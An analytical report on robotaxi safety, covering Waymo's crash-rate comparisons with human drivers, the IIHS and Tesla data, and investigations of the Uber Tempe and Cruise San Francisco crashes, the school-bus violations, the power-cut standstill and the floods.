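| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95 percent | 85 to 99 percent |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82 percent | 77 to 85 percent |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82 percent | 79 to 85 percent |

The counts follow from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals are calculated from Waymo's counts without allowing for uncertainty in the human rate, so they are slightly too narrow.

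News reports in 2026 quoted reductions in serious crashes of both 94 and 95 percent. The 94 percent figure comes from Waymo (2026), which covered 220 million miles up to March, and the 95 percent figure comes from the data to June. The difference means little, since a fourth serious crash would have lowered the reduction to 93 percent.

Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of the comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles and found significantly lower rates for all three types of crash in the table.

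### How Waymo calculates the human benchmark

The benchmark starts from police crash reports and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. The company then makes several adjustments:

1. It keeps only passenger vehicles on surface streets, leaving out freeways.
2. It gives each part of a city the same weight as it has in Waymo's own driving. If 10 percent of Waymo's miles are in one district, that district's human crash rate counts for 10 percent of the benchmark.
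3. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. The second figure is the right one to compare with a robotaxi.
4. It allows for unreported injuries. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes never reach the police, so the benchmark for injuries is the police-reported rate divided by 0.68.

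Without the last adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo doesn't adjust the other two benchmarks for under-reporting, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, found that human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m., when they are at least twice the average and up to six times the average at weekends. Waymo's cars drive disproportionately at dangerous times and in dangerous places, and people who drove in the same pattern would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver. Compared with human drivers matched for this pattern, Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes (interval 77 to 88 percent) and 90 percent fewer serious ones (78 to 100 percent) over 127 million miles.

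Some of the extra risk at night presumably comes from drunk and tired drivers. The benchmark includes them along with everyone else on the road, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Waymo says it can't easily calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive sober.

Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) also object that the average human drives an older car, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. But emergency braking can explain only a small part of the difference. By Waymo's estimate, it prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead. Those are about a quarter of all crashes, so it would prevent around 12 percent overall. In an analysis of insurance claims over 25 million miles, carried out with the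 reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury claims than recent car models and 92 percent fewer than cars in general.

The choice of benchmark has a larger effect when comparing cities. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is similar in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles. The human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so Waymo's rate is 90 percent lower in San Francisco and 71 percent lower in Phoenix. An error in the San Francisco benchmark would considerably change the result there.

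### An independent comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took crash reports that companies had filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police. Only 22 percent of 736 crashes met that standard. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

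Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is a 68 percent reduction, with an interval of roughly 60 to 76 percent if the human rate is treated as exact. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the reduction for injury crashes alone at 81 percent, very close to Waymo's own figure.

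The results varied by city. Waymo's cars had 76 percent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The San Francisco reduction is much smaller than Waymo's figure of 90 percent, but it includes minor crashes without injuries and covers only the period through the end of 2024.

This is good evidence that Waymo's safety advantage doesn't depend on the company's choice of method. The evidence isn't fully independent, though, because Waymo wrote the crash reports and supplied the mileage, which federal rules don't require companies to report.

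Robotaxis also often travel empty, which complicates the comparison with human drivers. Jang (2026) found in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that 52 percent of driverless crashes involved a car without passengers. Among fairly severe crashes, 28 percent of those involving driverless cars injured somebody, compared with 66 percent of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only robotaxis with passengers, the driverless figure rose to 44 percent, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the gap.

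That percentage describes how often a crash causes an injury, so it can't simply be subtracted from the 82 percent reduction in injury crashes per mile. Waymo's best answer is that crashes with airbag deployments also fell by 82 percent, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board.

### Which crashes remain

The overall reduction conceals large differences between types of crash. The table gives Waymo's figures for the main types of injury crash.

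| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96 percent |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48 percent |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93 percent |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97 percent |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82 percent |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86 percent |
| Follow-on from another crash | 55 | 23 | 59 percent |
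| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82 percent |

Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of human drivers'. In most of them, another vehicle probably ran into the Waymo car. Jang found that in fairly severe rear-end crashes, other vehicles ran into driverless cars about eight times as often as the reverse. If that ratio holds for Waymo's 88 rear-end injury crashes, the other driver failed to stop in nearly 80 of them.

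A robotaxi could still contribute to such crashes by braking abruptly and needlessly. Jang looked for signs of this and found that driverless cars were no more likely than human-driven ones to be stationary when another vehicle hit them from behind. But this comparison doesn't measure how hard the cars had braked.

These figures count against the claim that the remaining failures lie in unusual situations, at least if a failure means an injury crash, because being hit from behind is one of the most ordinary accidents. But these crashes may be a poor measure of the software's mistakes, since a car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it.

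An earlier study, *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), compared 2,100 accidents involving vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance to 35,113 accidents involving human drivers, matched for similar circumstances. Accidents with automated driving were less likely in most scenarios but more likely in two other ordinary conditions, by a factor of 5.25 at dawn or dusk and 1.98 when turning.

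Both conditions come up on almost any day of driving, so a real weakness in handling them would be worrying. However, comparing accidents with other accidents doesn't measure risk per mile. If a test fleet did about five times as large a share of its driving at dusk as ordinary motorists do, a similar ratio could appear even if its cars were just as safe.

Newer results on turns suggest the opposite. In Jang's data, crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a share of driverless crashes less than half their share of human crashes. Jang warns that the two studies are not directly comparable, partly because Abdel-Aty and Ding included driver-assistance systems. The dawn and dusk result is still a reason to publish crash rates by light condition, which Waymo doesn't do.

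### Deaths

The national death rate gives a rough idea of how many deaths to expect over Waymo's mileage with human drivers. Using NHTSA's figure for 2025:

- expected deaths = 271.3 million miles × 1.10 ÷ 100 million miles = about 3.0

The rate for the first half of 2026 gives 2.8. For 2022, a bad year, *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a rate of 1.34, which gives 3.6. These rates are national averages, so none exactly matches Waymo's driving.

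Waymo has now driven almost the distance that RAND calculated for a test without deaths, but at least one person has died in a crash involving its cars. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where an oncoming car hit him and drove off. He died in hospital. The Waymo car may have done nothing wrong, but the death still belongs in a comparison with human drivers, because the human death rate also includes deaths that the surviving driver could not have prevented.

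Even if this were the only death, it would prove little, because when three deaths are expected on average, chance alone produces one or none about 20 percent of the time. Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, so it counts them among serious crashes instead of reporting them separately.

The large reduction in serious injuries makes it likely that Waymo's cars are also involved in fewer deaths on city streets, since many crashes that seriously injure someone could have killed them. The inference is weaker for freeways, because speeds are higher there and Waymo's comparison uses a benchmark for surface streets. The company says its freeway mileage is still too limited for a separate freeway benchmark. The inference is also weaker for driving in snow, which is uncommon in Waymo's cities.

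### Tesla and other operators

Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat who could intervene. By mid-January 2026 it had reported 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles, according to Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers*. Tesla's estimate for human drivers is a minor crash every 229,000 miles, which led to headlines that its robotaxis crash four times as often as people.

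The comparison is unfair because NHTSA required companies to report even very minor contacts, many of which a private motorist would never mention to anyone. In 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Waymo's cars had one reported crash every 98,000 miles, so the same method would make them appear more than twice as dangerous as human drivers, which contradicts all the matched comparisons.

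In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs used a figure of one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. This introduces another error because the figure counts crashes rather than crashed vehicles. The equivalent figure for crashed vehicles is about one every 300,000 miles.

Comparing Tesla with Waymo is fairer because both reported to the same authority. But Tesla's 14 crashes are too few for a precise rate. Its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one crash every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000, a range that just includes Waymo's rate. Tesla's employees may also have prevented some crashes, which would make its software look safer than it is.

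Outsiders can learn little about what caused the crashes because Tesla redacts its descriptions of them. Two of the newer reports involve cars reversing into a pole or tree, which is an ordinary situation.

In July 2026, Tesla said that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and had "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). At Waymo's benchmark rate for Austin, human drivers would average about 1.2 injury crashes over that distance and would have none about 29 percent of the time. Tesla's record is therefore weak evidence of safety, even if "notable" includes every injury.

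Outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for most other operators. IIHS identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and 10 involving Amazon's Zoox, but neither company had published the mileage needed.

### Why disengagement reports are a poor substitute

Before there were enough driverless miles to compare crash rates, journalists and investors often ranked companies by their disengagements, or handovers of control to a human. California has long required companies testing there to report these. All else being equal, a car that needs a human to take over less often is presumably better.

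Companies' disengagement totals are hard to compare because their testing conditions usually differ. A company that tests in the centre of San Francisco and tells its safety drivers to take over at the first doubt will report far more disengagements than one that runs the same software on quiet suburban roads with more relaxed drivers. A takeover that turned out to be unnecessary also counts the same as one that prevented a fatal crash. Publishing a ranking makes these problems worse, because a company can improve its position by choosing easier routes or discouraging takeovers, and discouraging takeovers makes testing more dangerous.

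Disengagements also stop working as a measure when a company removes the safety driver, since nobody is on board to take over. They are still useful inside a company, where engineers can replay each one and work out what would have happened if the driver had not taken over.

Early accident reports were scarce. *Autonomous Vehicles: Disengagements, Accidents and Reaction Times* (2016) examined all twelve that companies had filed in California. The accidents all happened at low speed near junctions, and the automated car was at fault in only one, when it wrongly predicted that another vehicle would give way.

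### The argument from ordinary human error

Waymo's record supports a serious objection to the idea that unusual situations decide safety. Most human crashes happen in ordinary conditions, because drivers are distracted, drunk, tired or going too fast. A car that just watches the road, keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights every time should prevent a lot of harm. That would explain Waymo's large reductions in junction and single-vehicle crashes.

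Experts commonly attribute about nine in ten crashes to human error, according to Claims Journal (2020), but automation doesn't remove all of those errors. In 2020, IIHS researchers concluded from more than 5,000 crashes that self-driving cars might prevent only about a third if they drove much as people do. To prevent more, the cars would have to obey traffic laws and slow down in areas with many pedestrians, even if passengers would rather go faster, according to Automotive Fleet. Waymo's cars have reduced injury crashes by far more than a third, so their cautious driving probably matters as well as their attention.

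However, a car can have a low average crash rate and still be bad at unusual situations. As a hypothetical example, suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 90 through lapses in ordinary conditions and 10 in unusual situations. Over the same distance, a robotaxi has 90 percent fewer of the ordinary crashes but three times as many of the unusual ones, for a total of 9 + 30 = 39. It is much safer than people overall, but unusual situations cause more than three-quarters of its crashes. Nobody has sorted real crashes this way.

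The objection therefore shows that cars can save lives without mastering unusual situations, but not that they have mastered them. Waymo argues that its crash rates could not be so low if its cars couldn't handle many of the challenges that people face. This is convincing for common challenges that lead to injuries when a car handles them badly, such as another driver running a red light.

The crash record is less convincing for rarer faults. A fault that injures somebody once every 100 million miles would have added about three crashes to Waymo's 183, too few to notice in the total. Analysts also caution that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). Waymo's totals combine every software version it has used without a driver, so a fault introduced in the latest version would barely affect them.

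Some failures are missing from the comparison because the car doesn't touch anything. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance, as one did in Austin, may delay treatment without causing a crash. One that illegally passes a stopped school bus usually hits no one. Companies must report some crashes that their car may have contributed to without being hit, but Waymo leaves these out of its comparison because police data don't count vehicles that weren't in contact either. Koopman told Infobae that overall safety figures can serve as public relations, playing down edge cases and embarrassing traffic jams.

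### The Santa Monica collision

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child outside a school in Santa Monica, California. The car braked from about 17 mph to about 6 mph before the impact, according to *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*. The child reported minor injuries, and federal investigators opened a case.

Waymo said that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at 14 mph. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so the modelled driver would have hit the child with more than five times as much energy per kilogram of vehicle as the Waymo car did. On this view, the collision shows the technology working well.

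The answer depends heavily on what "the same situation" means. Waymo's model compares reactions to a child who has already appeared, presumably from the same initial speed of 17 mph. A careful driver passing a school might already have been going more slowly, the kind of caution the IIHS researchers wanted from self-driving cars.

A short calculation shows how much the initial speed matters. With steady braking, the square of the speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever the initial speed:

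- fall for the Waymo car = 17² − 6² = 253, which is enough to stop from √253, or about 16 mph
- fall for the modelled human = 17² − 14² = 93, which is enough to stop from √93, or just under 10 mph

The Waymo car might therefore have avoided the child if it had initially been going about 1 mph slower. The modelled human driver would have avoided the child from an initial speed of about 10 mph, or somewhat higher if the estimate includes the shorter distance a slower car covers before the driver reacts.

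Waymo's comparison may well be right about reactions, but it leaves out the decision of how fast to pass a school. We can't tell from a model of braking whether 17 mph was too fast, because that depends on how many children were nearby and how much of the pavement the car could see.

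## What incident investigations found, from Tempe in 2018 to the robotaxis of 2026

Crash rates don't explain why automated cars crash, but investigators can often find out because the car records what its sensors detected, how the software interpreted it and what the car did next. Two crashes, in Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023, are documented almost to the tenth of a second.

### Tempe, March 2018

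At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental automated driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road, far from any crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 m away and travelling at 44 mph. The software then kept changing its classification of her.

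| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and unknown object | alternating between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
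| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from the usual goal of objects in its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, that goal was normally to continue along the lane. The software assigned no goal to unknown objects and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. Judging by the lane widths, the woman walked roughly 9 m across the road while the car approached. A straight line through her positions would have led into the car's path, but the software never projected one. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

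When the software predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22.3 m from the point of impact and travelling at 43 mph, or 19.3 m/s. Stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of 19.3² ÷ (2 × 22.3), or about 8.4 m/s². Police calculated that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, so braking at full force instantly might just have prevented the collision, though real brakes take a moment to build up pressure.

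Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could increase to 5 m/s² per second. Reaching full braking would therefore have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left. In an emergency, the software also suppressed all braking for one second, without sounding an alarm, to check that the hazard was real and give the operator time to act. If a crash was unavoidable after that second, the software sounded an alert and began a gentle slowdown, rather than braking hard to soften the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

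Uber added the delay so that false alarms wouldn't make the car brake violently, and it relied on the operator to notice real emergencies. MIT's engineers had faced a similar trade-off in the Urban Challenge, when they made their software ignore slow movement so that it wouldn't detect cars that weren't there.

The operator didn't notice the pedestrian in time. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34 percent of the time that the car was moving looking down towards it. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. In a test at the site a few nights later, a police officer could see a colleague dressed like the pedestrian from 194 m away.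 An operator would normally see less far, since the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew that somebody would be there, but the distance still leaves a wide margin.

The Volvo also had automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was on because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse, but a fairly simple backup would probably have saved her life.

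After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's previous positions when its classification changed, to allow for people crossing anywhere, and to brake immediately. It also made Volvo's emergency braking work alongside its own system. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. This shows that the changes worked for the case that prompted them, but it is much weaker evidence that they would work for the next unfamiliar pedestrian.

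### San Francisco, October 2023

The second crash involved a Cruise car with nobody on board. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had been running driverless cars in San Francisco since 2021. Cruise (2024) published a report it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merged the timelines from the report and the analysis.

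On the night of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a green light. A woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. The Cruise car's software predicted that she would be out of its lane before the car arrived, so the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in the lane. She crossed that lane but then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way, and the Nissan hit her.

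Times below are relative to the moment the Cruise car hit her.

1. At −2.9 seconds, the Nissan struck the woman at about 22 mph. The Cruise car's cameras captured it. The software had predicted both of their paths, but only to check whether either would cross its own. It didn't consider that they might hit each other.
2. At −0.78 seconds, she landed in the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 m ahead. The car was doing 18.4 mph and could have avoided her only by starting to brake at that instant.
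3. At −0.25 seconds, the software commanded braking and steering. By then it was no longer tracking her reliably as a pedestrian and was reacting to something solid in the road.
4. At 0 seconds, the car hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her.
5. At 1.78 seconds, it came to a stop with her underneath.
6. At 1.83 seconds, it set off again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped for good 8.8 seconds after the impact.

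Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. The Cruise car responded about half a second after she landed, faster than the 1.1 seconds or more that people typically take to respond even to a hazard they expect. Koopman objects that the danger was visible much earlier, and that a pedestrian stranded in traffic, and then struck by another car a few feet away, is a strong reason to slow down.

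Exponent's published speeds suggest that the car could have avoided her by reacting to the Nissan's collision, although Exponent itself doubted this. The car was then about 23 m from the point where it would hit her. Even after a half-second delay, gentle braking at less than 2 m/s² would have stopped it in time, so the difficulty was recognising that a collision in the next lane mattered.

The car's second movement is harder to excuse, and Exponent accepted that an attentive human would have stopped to investigate. Cruise's software responded according to where the car had been hit. After some collisions it made an emergency stop and stayed there, but after a side impact it was supposed to pull over into the outermost lane. The woman was too close for the lidar to detect her properly, so the software got her position wrong and recorded a side impact. The car was already in the outermost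 lane, but because of a map error the software calculated that it still had to move.

One of the cameras showed her legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them. The car stopped after 20 feet because she was obstructing a rear wheel, which caused a difference in wheel speeds that triggered a fault response. Otherwise it might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

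The manoeuvre was meant to reach a minimal risk condition. Remote staff connected within 5 seconds, but the car had already started to move. Koopman argues that after a collision the car should wait for remote help before it moves. He suspects that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic had encouraged Cruise's engineers to design the car to clear the road quickly.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and changed it so that a car would stay put in this situation, according to NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025). The change addressed what the car did after a collision but not its failure to anticipate one.

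### The part that managers played

Software errors explain only part of either outcome. The NTSB found that Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff but no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two operators, one to watch the road and one to take notes. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars.

A camera filmed the operator at work, but investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had watched her recordings before the crash. Managers knew that some operators broke the ban on phones, because they had caught 18 of them doing so in roughly the previous ten months.

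The system's competence at routine driving made this arrangement more dangerous. The operator had completed the same loop 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. People find it hard to keep watching a machine when they rarely have to intervene. The NTSB calls this automation complacency and criticised Uber for not planning for it.

At Cruise, most of the management failures came after the crash. Remote staff in Arizona had seen the woman on the bonnet and the car pulling over, yet the company initially classed the event as a minor collision. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors did.

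By the next morning more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to Cruise's report. Executives were preoccupied with press stories that left out the Nissan. In meetings with regulators that day they played, or tried to play, a video of the whole event and waited for questions. In several meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The company's first two written reports to NHTSA also left it out.

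Engineers also asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it, citing the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Vogt resigned, and the company cut 24 percent of its staff and later stopped operating.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators but found no proof of deliberate deception. Its lawyers had not interviewed the regulators, and Koopman advises readers to assume that the report is as favorable to Cruise as possible. Even read that way, the report shows that Cruise's downfall had causes beyond one misjudged pull-over.

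### School buses and a fix that fell short

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for such a bus and then drove on before the arm had gone back in, according to Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA. By 5 December, school officials had counted 20 similar violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. In one of the Austin cases, the car passed the bus while a pupil who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

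The cars had usually detected the bus and slowed or stopped for it, but then moved off because of another rule. Waymo had designed its software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. According to the filing as quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the software could classify a waiting car as obstructing the bus and make it move. Giving way to buses is usually sensible, but here that rule overrode a legal duty to stay still. Waymo noted that the software for avoiding people and collisions continued to work, and nobody was hurt.

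Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November and filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the cars were now better than human drivers at handling stopped buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). His statement did not include the number of violations per stopped bus for either Waymo or human drivers, and both are needed to support that claim.

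The Austin school district already doubted the updates and asked Waymo to stay off the roads while buses were running, from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. In a letter quoted by Government Technology, its lawyers wrote that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". The district also tried to help Waymo gather training data on its buses, but the violations continued. More images of flashing lights were unlikely to resolve a conflict between two rules. Software was not always the only cause. In a case on 12 January 2026, which the NTSB is investigating, a remote assistant gave the car a wrong answer.

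On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall had worked. NHTSA noted that most of the incidents identified in its earlier investigation had happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

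A majority of incidents after the fix does not by itself prove that the fix failed, because the period after it was longer. The faulty software was in use for 89 days, from its release on 20 August until Waymo completed the update. Another 354 days passed before the query. Even if the fix had cut daily violations by 70 percent, more than half of the total would have come after it.

Waymo's reply weakens this defence. If the violations stopped in March, nearly all those after the November update happened within 104 to 134 days of it. For these to outnumber the earlier violations, the daily rate can't have fallen by more than about a third after the update. Fleet growth could hide a larger improvement per car, and closer scrutiny may have uncovered more cases. The most plausible explanation is still that the November update achieved little and that something later, perhaps further updates,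 worked better.

The lack of citations is encouraging, but some violations may have gone unnoticed or not been pursued. Schools were also closed for much of the summer.

### Dark traffic signals and a fleet that stopped together

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit roughly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic signals over a wide area. Human drivers are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's software included this rule. Waymo later reported that its cars had passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

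The cars sometimes sent requests to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. With so many traffic signals out, the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Cars waiting at junctions added to traffic jams that were already bad, and Waymo suspended the service.

A backlog of requests to remote staff can build abruptly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If a power cut raises that to 60, the queue grows by 20 a minute. Each car behaves cautiously and would cause little trouble alone, but after ten minutes 200 are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait five minutes.

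Human drivers also have trouble in a power cut, but they don't share one set of instructions or wait in one queue. The mileage formulas don't account for this danger because they treat failures as independent, and tests of a single car would not reveal it. A fleet might handle dark signals one at a time for years without a serious problem and still come to a standstill when they all go out at once.

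Waymo's remedy was to send cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively, and to revise the confirmation checks. This reduces the number of confirmation requests, but it relies more on the software in the same conditions that had prompted the checks.

### Flooded roads, closed lanes and fireworks

The car that drove into floodwater in San Antonio on 20 April 2026 had detected the water but only slowed down. Waymo filed a recall with NHTSA 16 days later, warning that a car entering deep water could go out of control. The defect affected both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system, so newer hardware had not fixed it.

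Engineers would probably hesitate to make a car stop for any water it detects, because most wet patches are harmless and a sudden stop on a fast road can cause a rear-end collision. The car needs to judge the water's depth, which is hard to tell from the surface. People also misjudge it, sometimes fatally. Waymo imposed restrictions on flood-prone roads the same day, but these did not improve the software's ability to judge depth.

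The June 2026 recall for freeway construction zones covered both failures to recognise a closure and software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Better recognition of cones and signs addresses only the first problem. Waymo also suspended its freeway service for a time. California banned freeway service about five months after the recall, which suggests the state did not consider the problem solved.

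Crowds and fireworks on the Fourth of July 2026 caused further trouble. A fireworks night combines flashes, smoke, closed streets and many people walking in the road, and a fleet that records data evenly through the year gets less than 0.3 percent of it on that date. But the date is fixed and cities announce their displays in advance, so a company can decide weeks earlier where its cars should not go, even if the software has never learned to handle these conditions.

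### Whether these were edge cases

In July 2026 NHTSA rejected the usual label for emergency scenes, a large group of these unusual situations, saying they "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". Companies tend to stress how rare such situations are. Vogt described the San Francisco crash as extremely rare, and according to Koopman, Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact an "insane hypothetical".

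Both sides can be right about how often these events happen, because an event that occurs once in a million miles comes up about once in 83 years for someone who drives 12,000 miles a year, but about four times a week for Waymo's fleet. Emergency scenes are surely much more common than that. Learner drivers study what to do when a fire engine approaches, so a company can hardly call such scenes unforeseeable.

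The incidents themselves mostly support the regulator.

| Incident | Was the situation foreseeable? | What mainly went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe, the collision | yes | a design that made no allowance for people crossing mid-block, and an unwatched operator |
| San Francisco, the collision | only in general terms | an unfamiliar combination of a pedestrian, a second car and a deflection into the lane |
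| San Francisco, the dragging | yes | a misplaced impact and a map error, with no check before moving |
| School buses | yes | two rules in conflict, then an ineffective fix |
| Power cut | yes | too many cars asking for help at once |
| Flood | yes | poor judgement after correct detection |
| Freeway construction zones | yes | missed closures and badly weighed hazards |

Tempe is perhaps the clearest case. Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber used motorised dummies to train them for this situation but left it out of the software. The central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath leading to the spot where the woman crossed. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

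Only the first impact in San Francisco looks new, and even that involved two common things, a busy crosswalk and a careless driver. The dragging could, in principle, have happened without such bad luck. Any company running cars in a city must expect that one will eventually hit a pedestrian, and its engineers can decide in advance what the car should do in the seconds afterward.

The industry's explanation is stronger for combinations of events than for single events. Engineers can list school buses, floods and dark signals and write a response to each, but they can't list every way a sensible rule for one may interfere with another. The school-bus violations arose from that kind of interference. Such failures are therefore harder to prevent than the regulator's phrase might imply, though that doesn't make the situations rare.

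The investigations therefore support a narrower version of the claim that the remaining failures lie in unusual situations. Most of these cars failed when something departed from simple driving along a clear road, but most of those departures were situations that every experienced driver has met or at least learned about.

### Why case reports can't measure risk

Investigations start with failures, so they rarely count the times a car handled the same situation correctly. Waymo's 26 school bus violations in Austin and Atlanta by early December 2025 could represent one encounter in ten or one in ten thousand, and those rates would call for very different responses. The 7,000 dark signals are an exception, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of signals where a car got stuck.

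The Cruise investigation came closest to providing such a comparison. NHTSA examined 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians and found five collisions, fewer than one in 200 reported conflicts. Three of the collisions caused injuries, and in all five the car had taken evasive action. This isn't a rate for all encounters with pedestrians, because uneventful ones would not have produced a report.

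People are also more likely to notice some failures than others. The federal school-bus investigation began with a video broadcast by an Atlanta television station, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NHTSA reasoned that a fleet covering 2 million miles a week had probably passed stopped school buses before without anyone reporting it. A school bus has a driver who can report a violation, but when a robotaxi misjudges a gap at an empty junction and doesn't crash, nobody is there to report it.

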